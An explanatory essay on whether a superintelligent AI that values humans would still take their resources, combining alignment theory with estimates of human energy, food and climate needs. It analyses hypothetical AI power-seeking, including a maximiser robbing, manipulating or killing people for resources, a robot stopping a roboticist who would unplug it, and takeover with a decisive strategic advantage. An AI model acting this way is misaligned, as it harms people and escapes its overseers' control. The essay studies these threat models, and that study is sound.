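# Minimal human needs, and whether an AI that values humans would still take their resources

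## The question and the concepts it rests on

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to. One of the oldest arguments in the field concerns physical resources. Humans live on a share of the world's energy and matter, which could also be used to run and build machines. Solar panels could capture the sunlight that now falls on a wheat field, the river that waters the field could cool computers, and the iron and carbon in soil, buildings and living things could become machine parts. If an AI far more capable than all of humanity could use these resources to pursue some goal, what would happen to the people who depend on them?

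The answer depends on the AI's goal and on how much people need compared with what the AI would lose by leaving it to them. It also depends on the meaning of a few terms, mostly from economics, that writers do not always use in the same way.

### Utility functions and maximisers

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For a chess-playing robot, the number might be how many games it wins. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) explains the need for such numbers with a robot that plays both chess and checkers. The robot eventually has to choose between the two games, so it needs a common scale, such as one point for a win at chess and half a point for a win at checkers.

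Since an agent can seldom be sure what its actions will lead to, it has to weigh outcomes by their chances. The expected utility of a plan is the sum, over all the outcomes the plan could have, of

probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome.

A maximiser is an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected utility, however small the gain over the next best plan. Suppose a maximiser's utility is the number of paperclips in existence. One plan yields 899,999 paperclips for certain. Another has a 90% chance of yielding a million and a 10% chance of yielding none, for an average of 900,000. The maximiser picks the gamble because its expected yield is one paperclip higher. It would still do so if the gamble also flooded a town, because its utility counts only paperclips.

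Omohundro's reason for expecting a capable AI to behave like this is a theorem from microeconomics. If an agent's choices do not fit the maximising of some utility function under some set of probabilities, the agent can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. In Omohundro's example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis drives in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more reserved about this step, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone ready to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of removing them. The theorem is a good reason to study maximisers as a model of very capable AI, but it does not establish that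 any particular system is a maximiser.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and mistakes in goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final one. If an AI's final goal is to calculate the digits of pi, buying processors is an instrumental goal.

Bostrom argues that intelligence, in the sense of skill at prediction and at choosing means to ends, puts almost no limit on what a system's final goal can be. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. An extremely intelligent system could, for example, care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on Boracay. A common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, a system could be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to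 grasp them. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not imply that sand-counters are likely or that engineers could install any goal they liked.

Engineers might well try to give an AI a good goal and instead give it a misspecified objective, which is a goal that differs from what they wanted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, repeat an example from Soares's earlier work in which an AI directed to cure cancer might kidnap people to experiment on, or spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. Its makers also wanted other things that they left out of the instruction. Makers can also include everything but get the weights wrong, so that a slightly faster cure outweighs a person's consent. Or they can define a term badly. Omohundro describes a chess robot whose makers tell it to make its internal count of games won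 as large as possible. The robot raises the count directly instead of playing chess.

The AI at the far end is indifferent, meaning that its utility does not depend at all on what happens to humans. The chess robot and the sand-counter are both indifferent in this sense. The arguments about resources are unsettling because indifference involves no ill will. Indifference alone can give a system incentives to manipulate, exploit or compete with the people who run it, according to *New paper*, a short notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director.

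### Why resources help with almost any goal

The idea that harmless-looking goals can lead to competition with people goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argues that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their utility functions, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom prefers the term "instrumental convergence", meaning that some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom remarks that people feel no drive to file tax returns but do so to avoid trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

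The case for resources is the simplest. An agent that gains energy, matter or computing power can still carry out all its earlier plans, since it can leave the gain unused, and it can usually carry out some new ones. Its best available plan is therefore at least as good as before. So a maximiser has a reason to acquire resources whenever they make a better plan possible and acquiring them uses up less than it brings in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have proved this for a simple model. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies the idea to the chess robot. The robot needs computers to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks both serve its goal. It can get what other agents own by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. Its utility function attaches no penalty to any of these, and it will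 choose among them by how much each uses up and how much it brings in.

Bostrom thinks an AI with no rivals would have reason to keep acquiring resources long after it had enough computers to run on. With mature technology, energy and matter can serve almost any purpose, including faster thought, backup copies and stronger defences. Getting more would also take much less effort, because a single probe able to copy itself could start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about one planet would have reason to harvest the space around it, both to compute better uses for the planet and to guard it. Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily gather and convert resources, and that an agent with equally powerful rivals faces strategic complications that he admits nobody understands well.

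### Minsky's machine

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, proposed a thought experiment that combines these ideas. In the version that Benson-Tilsen and Soares retell from a standard textbook, an AI sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The AI may decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof more efficiently.

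Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it does not. It has a 90% chance of success with the computers it already has, and a 95% chance if it turns the planet into computers. The expected utilities are 0.90 and 0.95, so a maximiser turns the planet into computers. It would do the same if this raised its chances only from 90% to 90.0001%, because its utility function gives no weight to farms, cities or the people in them.

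The Riemann hypothesis, which Minsky chose as a problem that seemed hard enough to need a planet's resources, turned out to need far less. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is a library of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct a day later, in the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

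Minsky's example therefore still illustrates the logic of maximising, but no longer the difficulty of the task. Events did not test that logic, because Claude had no means of taking over the Earth, and nobody has shown that it maximises anything as simple as the chance of a proof. The logic would apply even after the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the library, several independent programs checked it, and the Lean community declared full confidence, which was enough for human purposes. But a maximiser whose utility depended on the proof being correct would still have a reason to keep running checks, as long as each one raised its confidence a little and it had no better use for the machines. Bostrom makes this argument about an AI verifying its own finished work.

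### Two senses of "human-compatible"

The obvious fix is to make the AI's utility function value humans. People who call such an AI "human-compatible" can mean two things.

An AI values humans in the weak sense if it has a human-regarding utility function, meaning one that gives human outcomes some positive weight. Suppose an AI gets one point for every paperclip and a thousand points for every living person. If the energy and materials that keep one person alive would make a million paperclips, the AI scores higher by taking them. If each living person were worth a billion points instead, the AI would have a strong reason to keep as many people alive as it could, perhaps packed together in conditions nobody would choose, because it gets no points for how they live. Both versions are human-regarding. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar conclusion in their model, where an agent may interfere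 with the region humans occupy even if it places some value on that region.

The strong sense requires a human-aligned utility function, one whose best reachable outcome humans would accept on reflection. An AI with such a function could still use resources, since people might gladly let it mine asteroids or cover a desert with solar panels. The phrase "on reflection" excludes consent that the AI obtains by deceiving people or wearing them down.

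The outcomes an AI can reach depend on its situation. Bostrom describes an AI that cares only about the digits of pi, but for which cooperating with people is the best way to get more digits. Its best reachable outcome may then suit humans very well. Its behaviour changes as soon as it expects more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating. An AI is human-aligned in a useful sense only if its best reachable outcome remains acceptable to humans when it becomes powerful enough to do without them.

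The question about resources is different for each of the two senses. By definition, a human-aligned AI would not take what people need against their considered wishes, so the uncertainty is about whether anyone can build such a system and recognise it before it is powerful. The definition of a human-regarding AI leaves open whether it would take those resources. That depends on how much weight it gives humans, which of their needs count, and what it gives up by meeting them. People disagree about whether even a very slight weight would be enough to keep humans alive.

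### Taking resources, killing people, leaving them powerless

The AI taking the resources and everyone dying are different outcomes, and either can happen without the other. Discussions of the subject often go straight from the first to the second.

An AI could take nearly all resources without killing anyone. As Omohundro notes, most resources are in space, and an AI could claim all of those while farms on Earth went on producing food. People would die only if the AI left them with less than the survival minimum, which is the food, water, air, warmth and shelter a person needs to stay alive. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do expect a powerful, indifferent agent to strip the region humans live in with little regard for whether it stays livable. But concluding that humans would go extinct requires a further premise about how much the agent removes and how fast.

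An AI could also kill people because they threatened it, even if it had no use for their resources. Bostrom observes in a footnote that humans are certainly physical resources and might also be threats. If Omohundro's chess robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, regardless of what the roboticist consumes or owns. Showing that people could live on a tiny fraction of an AI's resources therefore weakens its reason to kill them for resources, but not its reason to kill them as threats.

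Humans might also live on with little power. The AI would control the land, the energy and the important decisions, and people would receive an allowance. That allowance could be the bare survival minimum, the decent-living minimum (the larger amount of energy and materials needed for health, housing, schooling and a part in society), or something lavish. Humans could lose their say over the future without anyone dying, and many might reject that outcome on reflection even if it were comfortable. A human-regarding AI could still rank it highest, while a human-aligned AI could do so only if people would accept it.

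### The assumption that the AI could do it

Nearly all of these arguments share the premise that the AI could take the resources if it chose to. Omohundro describes what systems will do once they are sufficiently powerful. Bostrom's strongest claims concern a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals or opposition. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model describes what a sufficiently powerful agent would do "assuming it could find some way to do it". They apply it to an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that humans cannot prevent what it does. But if an AI is not much stronger than humanity as a whole, trade may be the most efficient way for it to achieve its goals, in which case their model predicts that it will trade.

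## What humans need to stay alive, in energy and materials

Research on human needs by space engineers, physiologists and energy researchers provides rough figures for both the survival minimum and the decent-living minimum. In the table, a watt (W) is one joule of energy per second, a kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts and a terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts.

| Level of provision | What the figure counts | One person | 8 billion people |
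|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | Energy in food | 100 W | 0.8 TW |
| Breathing, drinking and eating | Oxygen, water and dry food | 5 kg a day | 40 million tonnes a day |
| Sealed habitat that grows its own food | Electricity | about 40 kW | about 320 TW |
| Subsistence on a working biosphere | Sunlight falling on farmland | 30–400 kW | 260–3,200 TW |
| Decent-living minimum | Energy delivered to users | 500–700 W | 4–6 TW |
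| Present world energy use | Energy in fuels and other sources | 2.5 kW | about 20 TW |

The rows measure different things, so they do not form a steadily rising scale. Decent living seems to need much less energy than a sealed habitat because energy statistics leave out the sunlight that grows crops and keeps the planet warm. An AI that took the sunlight would have to replace it.

### Food, water and oxygen

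A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts (0.8 TW). This calculation appears in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The 100-watt figure is consistent with *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, by Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, which assumes 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories a day for an average person, including children and the elderly. Active adults need more. A NASA table in Lunarpedia's *Needs and Effluents* assumes 137 watts, and NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) gives 3,035 kilocalories a day, or 147 watts.

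The body can use this energy only as food, so an AI that set aside 800 gigawatts of electricity for humanity would feed nobody unless it could also turn that electricity into food.

A person needs only about 5 kg of oxygen, food and water a day. NASA's design figures for a space station, reproduced in Wheeler's *Bioregenerative Life Support for Sustainability in Space* (2022), allow 0.83 kg of oxygen, 0.62 kg of dry food and 3.56 kg of water for drinking and food. The same table adds 26 kg of water for washing and flushing, but little of this is necessary for survival. The National Space Society's *Regenerative Life Support* itemises the table and assigns nearly half of this water to laundry. NASA's (2023) planning figures for long missions allow only 0.4 kg of hygiene water a day.

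On Earth, oxygen and drinking water are much easier to supply than food. Eight billion people consume about 2.4 billion tonnes of oxygen a year, and the atmosphere holds enough to last roughly half a million years at that rate. Desalinating enough seawater for one person's drinking and cooking takes less than a watt of continuous power.

### Why food takes so much light

Nearly all food energy starts as sunlight, but most of that energy is lost before it reaches us as food. The losses are easiest to trace by starting with 100 watts of food and working backwards.

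People can eat only part of a plant. *Agriculture for Space* (Wheeler, 2017) describes a Soviet experiment in which 37.4 kg of 117 kg of dry plant matter, or 32%, was edible. At that ratio, plants have to store energy at about 310 watts to provide 100 watts of food.

The next loss is in photosynthesis. A leaf needs at least eight photons (particles of light) to fix one atom of carbon. It gives off the surplus energy as heat, and the plant then burns some of its sugar to stay alive. Wheeler puts the practical maximum at about 1 gram of dry matter per mole of usable photons. A gram of dry plant matter contains about 17 kilojoules and a mole of those photons about 217, so the maximum efficiency is about 8%. Full stands of crops in the Soviet experiment reached an estimated 7–9%. At 8%, storing 310 watts takes about 3.9 kW of usable light.

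Plants can use only about 45% of the energy in sunlight, mainly the visible part, so the 3.9 kW of usable light requires about 8.7 kW of sunlight, or 87 times the energy in the food.

That is for well-fed plants in a controlled chamber with extra carbon dioxide. Fields do much worse because they stand bare for part of the year and lose growth to cold, drought and pests. The best rice and soybean fields feed about 61 people per hectare, or one person per 160 square metres, according to Meyer (2023), in *Electrical Requirements for a Spectrum of Multi-Stage Space Farms*. Farmland receives roughly 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day, night and the seasons, so even on these fields each person's food takes some 33 kW of sunlight. Liu (2025), in *The cost of O’Neil habitation*, uses a more ordinary figure of half an acre, or 2,000 square metres, for a vegetarian diet with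 dairy. That area receives about 400 kW of sunlight, four thousand times the energy in the food the person eats.

### Growing food in a sealed habitat

An AI might use up the biosphere and keep people in sealed habitats. The closest thing to a full test of such habitats is BIOS-3, the Soviet facility in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, that produced the harvest above. Crews of up to three lived there for as long as four to six months. Wheeler reports that plants supplied all their oxygen, recycled all their water and provided up to 70% of their food. The crews also ate stored food such as meat, and the crops needed fertiliser from outside.

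Two plant chambers produced 37.4 kg of edible matter in two months, almost exactly what NASA's figures allow one person to eat in that time. Twenty 6-kW lamps lit each chamber, so feeding one person took 240 kW of lamp power, of which less than 10 kW reached the plants as usable light.

Equipment has since improved. A greenhouse that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran in Antarctica drew an average of 0.8 kW per square metre of crops, compared with the 2.1 kW planners had assumed, according to DLR's *EDEN ISS project presents results of a new greenhouse concept* (2019). Wheeler estimates that growing one person's food takes about 50 square metres, which at 0.8 kW per square metre comes to 40 kW per person. For 8 billion people, that is 320 TW, about sixteen times present world energy use. This estimate is crude because the Antarctic greenhouse grew mainly lettuce, cucumbers and tomatoes,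 and its 268 kg harvest contained only enough calories to feed one person for about three weeks. Wheat and potatoes yield far more calories but do best under strong light.

Meyer's worst-case estimates for space farms range from 1 to 117 kW per person. The low figure is for an early settlement whose farm is still under construction, and the high figure is for a farm that produces a surplus. Meyer assumes the lamps are always on and finds that pumps and fans usually use more power than the lights.

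A capable AI could probably use less than 40 kW. Good LEDs turn more than half their electricity into usable light, which would bring the lighting down to 6–8 kW. The AI could also use electricity to make food without plants, by chemical synthesis or with bacteria that feed on hydrogen. If a tenth of the electrical energy ended up in food, 1 kW per person would be enough. But nobody has yet lived for years on such a diet, so this is a guess about future technology.

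The rest of the habitat also needs power. Skylab, the first American space station, supplied 2.67 kW per crew member for all uses, including life support and experiments, according to *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*. Its food came from Earth. A comfortable habitat also needs a lot of material. Liu's rough design for a rotating space colony with farms, parks and suburban houses requires about 2,400 tonnes per person, most of it soil.

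### Living off a working biosphere

Earth already provides soil and sunlight. Late Stone Age foragers used about 5 gigajoules (5 billion joules) of energy per person a year, including food and firewood, according to an estimate that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite. That is an average of about 160 watts per person. But foraging takes so much living land that it could support less than 1% of today's population.

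Farming supports the other needs, and it takes a lot of land and water. In *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards*, Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues estimate that giving everyone a decent standard of living with 2015 technology would take 22 million square kilometres of farmland, about a seventh of the world's land, and 1,518 billion cubic metres of water a year. That is more than 500 litres of water per person a day, over 150 times what a person drinks and uses in food. Nutrition accounts for between half and 85% of this water, depending on the country.

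A sealed farm needs a similar amount of water. Wheeler gives 5 to 10 litres per square metre a day for crops grown in water, or 250 to 500 litres for the 50 square metres one person needs. The habitat can collect the vapour the plants give off and use it again. On Earth, evaporation and rain recycle water too, but only while sunlight drives them and the climate stays roughly as it is. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but people depend on that part reaching the ground.

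### The range of conditions people can survive

People also need air of the right composition at a tolerable temperature. NASA's standards for crews specify 18–27°C and an oxygen pressure of 145–155 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), close to that of air at sea level. A later version of the brief, NASA (2023), sets a carbon dioxide limit of 3 mmHg. These limits are meant to keep crews healthy and working well. The BIOS-3 crews lived for months in air that averaged over 1% carbon dioxide, more than twice NASA's limit.

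The lethal limits are wider but still narrow compared with conditions on other planets, or with those that suit machines:

- **Heat.** The body has to hold its core near 37°C, and few people survive a core temperature much above 42°C. Sweating stops working when the air is both hot and humid. The usual measure is the wet-bulb temperature, which a thermometer shows when wrapped in a wet cloth. At 35°C on that scale even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours, and laboratory tests on young adults found that body temperature starts to climb out of control at around 31°C.
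- **Cold.** Clothing and heating let people live in Antarctica, but the heart may stop if the core falls below about 28°C.
- **Oxygen.** People live permanently at about 5,000 metres, where its pressure is little more than half that at sea level. Below about 60 mmHg, the level at 8,000 metres, someone who has not adapted soon passes out, and even adapted climbers slowly deteriorate. Too much is also dangerous, since several days above about 380 mmHg damages the lungs.
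- **Air pressure.** People can live at a third of normal pressure if the air is rich in oxygen, as it was on Skylab. Below about 47 mmHg, water boils at body temperature.

An industrial expansion could kill people by pushing the climate or the atmosphere past one of these limits, even if it took none of their food or water.

### Needs that cannot replace one another

Economists call two goods complements when having more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. For the body, the basic needs are complements in an extreme form. If a person needs an amount *r* of something and gets an amount *x*, the ratio *x*/*r* has to be at least 1 for every need:

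min(*x*₁/*r*₁, *x*₂/*r*₂, …, *x*ₙ/*r*ₙ) ≥ 1.

Survival depends on the scarcest necessity, so someone with ten times the food they need but a tenth of the water dies of thirst, even though their average supply is about five times what they need. A lack of oxygen kills in minutes, a lack of water in days and a lack of food in weeks. Too much oxygen can also be fatal, as can temperatures that are too high or too low.

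The body can't substitute one need for another, but with the right machines, electricity can desalinate seawater, heat a room or split water to release oxygen. Making one person's oxygen this way would take roughly 200 watts, twice the energy in the person's food. A total in watts is therefore meaningful only if equipment exists to turn the energy into each thing people need. The same caution applies to higher living standards. In *Closing decent living gaps in energy and emissions scenarios*, Kikstra, Daioglou and colleagues (2025) group energy needs into buildings, transport and industry for lack of finer data, and warn against concluding that the needs within each group can replace one another.

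### The decent-living minimum

In 2018 the energy researchers Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min listed the material things that people everywhere need for a decent life. Each item has to serve a basic need without stopping other people from meeting theirs. It also has to be either the only way to meet that need or the way that people around the world overwhelmingly prefer.

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues set a quantity for each item in the inventory. Each person gets 15 square metres of living space, 50 litres of water a day, 4 kg of new clothes a year and between 5,000 and 15,000 km of travel. A household of four shares a cooker, a fridge-freezer and a laptop. The inventory also includes schools, hospitals and phones. They then multiplied each quantity by the energy needed per unit with the most efficient technology available, including the energy used in construction and manufacturing.

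The result is 15.3 GJ of final energy per person a year, or about 490 watts. Final energy is the energy that reaches users as electricity or fuel, after losses in power stations and refineries. Growing, moving and preparing food takes about 3 GJ, not counting the energy in the food itself, and travel takes another 3 GJ. The total for the population the team expects in 2050 is 149 exajoules (billion gigajoules) a year, over 60% below the world's final energy use when they wrote. The team points out that models like this tend to give figures that are too low, because a modeller is more likely to forget an item than to count it twice. Their figure rises to about 40 GJ per person with more generous consumption and less advanced technology.

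*Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world* (Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues, 2021) estimates that, with present technology, each person needs about 17 GJ a year, plus a one-time 290 exajoules overall to build the missing homes, transport and other infrastructure. The 2025 update by Kikstra and colleagues puts the current need at 22.3 GJ, or about 710 watts, with most countries between 17 and 35 GJ. Most of the difference between this and the lowest estimate, by Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, is in transport, which takes 11.8 GJ in the update and only about 3 GJ in the lowest estimate. *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* (Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 studies, also found that estimates of transport needs vary the most. A range of 500 to 700 watts per person is reasonable, but the lower end assumes that the world's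 housing and transport have already been rebuilt.

Vélez-Henao and colleagues put the material minimum at 26 to 29 tonnes of buildings, roads, vehicles and appliances per person. Existing stocks would have to grow by only 12% to give everyone a decent standard of living, according to *New study estimates that moderate additions to societies’ material stocks* (2025), from BOKU, a university in Vienna.

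Present energy use is well above all this. Around 2020 the world used nearly 600 exajoules a year of primary energy, which counts fuels before conversion losses. That was about 80 GJ, or 2.5 kW, per person. Kikstra and colleagues calculate that two-thirds of final energy use goes on consumption beyond decent living, while billions of people still lack some of what decent living requires. Average use therefore doesn't show whether everyone has enough. Millward-Hopkins reports in *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living* that bringing everyone up to the minimum could take twice as much energy if the world stays unequal.

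### What the survival minimum leaves out

The NASA tables list what an adult crew member needs each day to stay alive. They include nothing for having or raising children. If an AI supplied only these amounts to everyone alive today, humans would die out in little more than a century.

They also leave out company, freedom and a say in one's own life, which theories of basic needs do count. Len Doyal and Ian Gough, whose 1991 book is a starting point for research on decent living, separate needs, which are the same for everyone, from satisfiers, the things that meet those needs in a given culture. Everybody needs to take part in society, but one person may do it through a village meeting and another through a phone. The lists in this tradition include physical health and safety, social and political participation, and autonomy, which education helps people to develop. The capabilities approach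 of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum focuses more on what people are able to do and be. On that view, food that a guard can withhold at will is worth less than the same food from one's own field.

Decent-living research covers the material side of these needs by including schools, phones and travel. Kikstra and colleagues call their approach a partial implementation of the theories, and Millward-Hopkins and colleagues stress that the material items are not sufficient on their own. A comfortable prison could supply nearly everything in the inventory without providing autonomy. There is no figure in watts for autonomy, and it may take very little energy, but it limits what whoever controls the energy may do. That limit could matter more to an AI than the energy itself.

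### How many people

Every total so far is for 8 billion people. Humanity could survive as a species with far fewer, and an AI told only to keep humans in existence might support no more than that. Biologists use the term "minimum viable population" for the smallest population likely to last for a long time. It has to be large enough to avoid serious inbreeding and to recover from accidents and epidemics.

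Published estimates of the smallest viable population differ widely. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed a rule of thumb of 50 breeding individuals to avoid inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt. These are "effective" numbers, which assume an idealised population that mates at random, and a real population usually has to be several times larger. In 2007 Lochran Traill and colleagues pooled estimates for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200 individuals. The most relevant work on humans concerns starships whose crews would live and die on board. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated that 98 people could be enough for a voyage of 6,300 years if the crew followed strict rules about who had children with whom. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended about 40,000 people, which allowed for free choice of partners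 and a catastrophe on the way.

A group of any of these sizes might still lack the skills to run a modern economy, which may take many more people. If an AI did that work, 40,000 people would need 4 megawatts of food energy. Even in sealed habitats, at 40 kilowatts per person, they would use 1.6 gigawatts, about as much as one large nuclear reactor produces.

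## What it would cost an AI to leave humans what they need

People use very little energy by astronomical standards. The Sun emits 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts, according to *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm*, a feasibility study of solar collectors in space. At the Earth's orbit, this light is spread over a sphere 300 million kilometres across, and the Earth blocks a disc that covers one part in 2.2 billion of the sphere's area. The Earth therefore intercepts about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 174,000 TW.

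An AI could keep people alive without preserving the Earth, because people need so little energy. The food that 8 billion people eat supplies 0.8 TW, which is about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output and about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

| Provision for 8 billion people | Power | Compared with present world energy use | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in food | 0.8 TW | 4% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
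| Decent-living minimum | 4–6 TW | 20–30% | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Sealed habitats that grow their own food | 320 TW | 16 times | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| All the sunlight the Earth intercepts | 174,000 TW | 8,700 times | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

An AI that had just taken over would have only the energy that Earth's existing industry produces. A decent living for everyone would take roughly a quarter of that energy, and the AI could not provide sealed habitats for the whole population. Once it had collectors all around the Sun, the habitats would take less than a trillionth of its energy.

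Besides giving up some energy, the AI would have to avoid projects that make the Earth unlivable, or carry them out more slowly.

### Collectors around the Sun

A Dyson swarm is a vast number of solar collectors orbiting a star. A complete swarm around the Sun would catch nearly all its light. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would kill people by building one, even if it never used their bodies for fuel, because the Earth would freeze without sunlight.

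Whether the Earth would freeze depends on where the swarm's heat goes. Collectors turn sunlight into electricity, machines turn the electricity into heat, and the heat leaves as infrared radiation. If a complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would still receive about as much power as it does now, so it would freeze only if the AI sent the heat elsewhere. But plants cannot grow on infrared, so farming would end even if the temperature stayed bearable.

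The AI could leave a gap in the swarm for the Earth's sunlight. If Anyone Builds It points out two difficulties. Collectors closer to the Sun naturally orbit faster than the Earth, so a gap that keeps pace with the Earth is hard to maintain. The infrared from the other collectors would also cook the planet unless the AI aimed it carefully. Full sunlight plus an equal amount of infrared would roughly double the power reaching the Earth and warm it by more than 50 K. (A kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius.)

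Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit would not block its sunlight, but they would trap heat. A complete sphere there would warm the Earth by 140 K, according to *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a Universe Today article on work by the solar-energy researcher Ian Marius Peters. To keep the Earth habitable, *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) proposes a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would turn 4% of the Sun's power into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 K. The panels would contain 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon, and would cover 22% of the sphere, as Peters told pv magazine.

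If that were the best available design, the AI would have to give up nearly four-fifths of the electricity it could get from a complete sphere to spare the Earth, far more than one part in 2.2 billion. A capable AI could probably do better by steering the infrared away or shading the Earth from it, and Peters expects larger structures to need some system for controlling the planet's temperature. But the sunlight fraction only accounts for leaving the Earth its light, not for the engineering that would keep the rest of the swarm from overheating the planet.

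### The biosphere as fuel

Soares also suggests that an AI would burn the biosphere for energy. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. This is about right. Living things contain some 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in land plants, and burning them would release roughly 10⁸ joules per square metre of land. Sunlight delivers a little over 10⁷ joules per square metre a day.

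The whole biosphere would yield about 2 × 10²² joules of energy. The world now uses that much in a little over thirty years, so it might well be useful to a young AI-run industry, although proven reserves of coal, oil and gas hold roughly twice as much. The Sun emits the same amount in 50 millionths of a second. Human bodies would supply a negligible share of the biosphere's energy, since they contain only about a ten-thousandth of its carbon.

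Soares answers such comparisons by arguing that an indifferent AI can take both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as burning the biosphere yields more energy than gathering it uses up. That is correct for an indifferent AI, but for one that values humans, the size of the loss matters. By leaving the biosphere alone, it would give up about as much energy as sunlight delivers to land in a week.

### Waste heat

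The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Soares, considers damage to the climate from rapid industrial growth much more important than a Dyson swarm, and also easier to believe. Industry could do this damage with heat alone, even if it gave off no greenhouse gases. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so extra heat warms the planet until it radiates as much as it receives. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive a formula for the warming, which in simplified notation is

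ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1].

Here *T*₀ is the temperature without the extra heat, *Q* is the extra heat and *F* is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, about 120,000 TW, or 240 watts per square metre on average.

Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have released add 2.7, so waste heat hardly affects the global climate today. Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would add 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as those gases, and would require about 1,200 TW, or 60 times present energy use. The formula gives a warming of 0.6 K if *T*₀ is 255 K, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space, and 0.7 K if *T*₀ is the surface average of 288 K. Waste heat equal to 10% of absorbed sunlight would warm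 the planet by 6 or 7 K.

These figures leave out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Feedbacks would probably at least double the warming. At the 10% level, that would make much of the tropics too hot to survive in. Balbi and Lingam tested their formula against climate simulations of heat from industrial regions in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K, so the formula seems to underestimate warming.

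*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines a "Kelvin Limit" at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, that takes about 11,000 times present energy use. The oceans would slow the warming at first because they take a long time to heat up, but people would die long before the surface reached 373 K. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a scenario in which an AI uses the oceans as coolant for its computers. Boiling them away would take about as much energy as the Earth intercepts from the Sun in 650 years.

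How much heat energy use adds to the Earth depends on the source. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) notes that fossil and nuclear power add new heat, while solar and wind power only redirect energy that was already arriving. Balbi and Lingam add that solar panels usually produce some new heat too, because they are darker than what they cover. If a panel that reflects 10% of sunlight covers a surface that reflects 30%, the extra 20% it absorbs becomes new heat. If the panel turns a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, each watt of electricity adds 0.8 watts of new heat, compared with about 3 watts for a nuclear plant.

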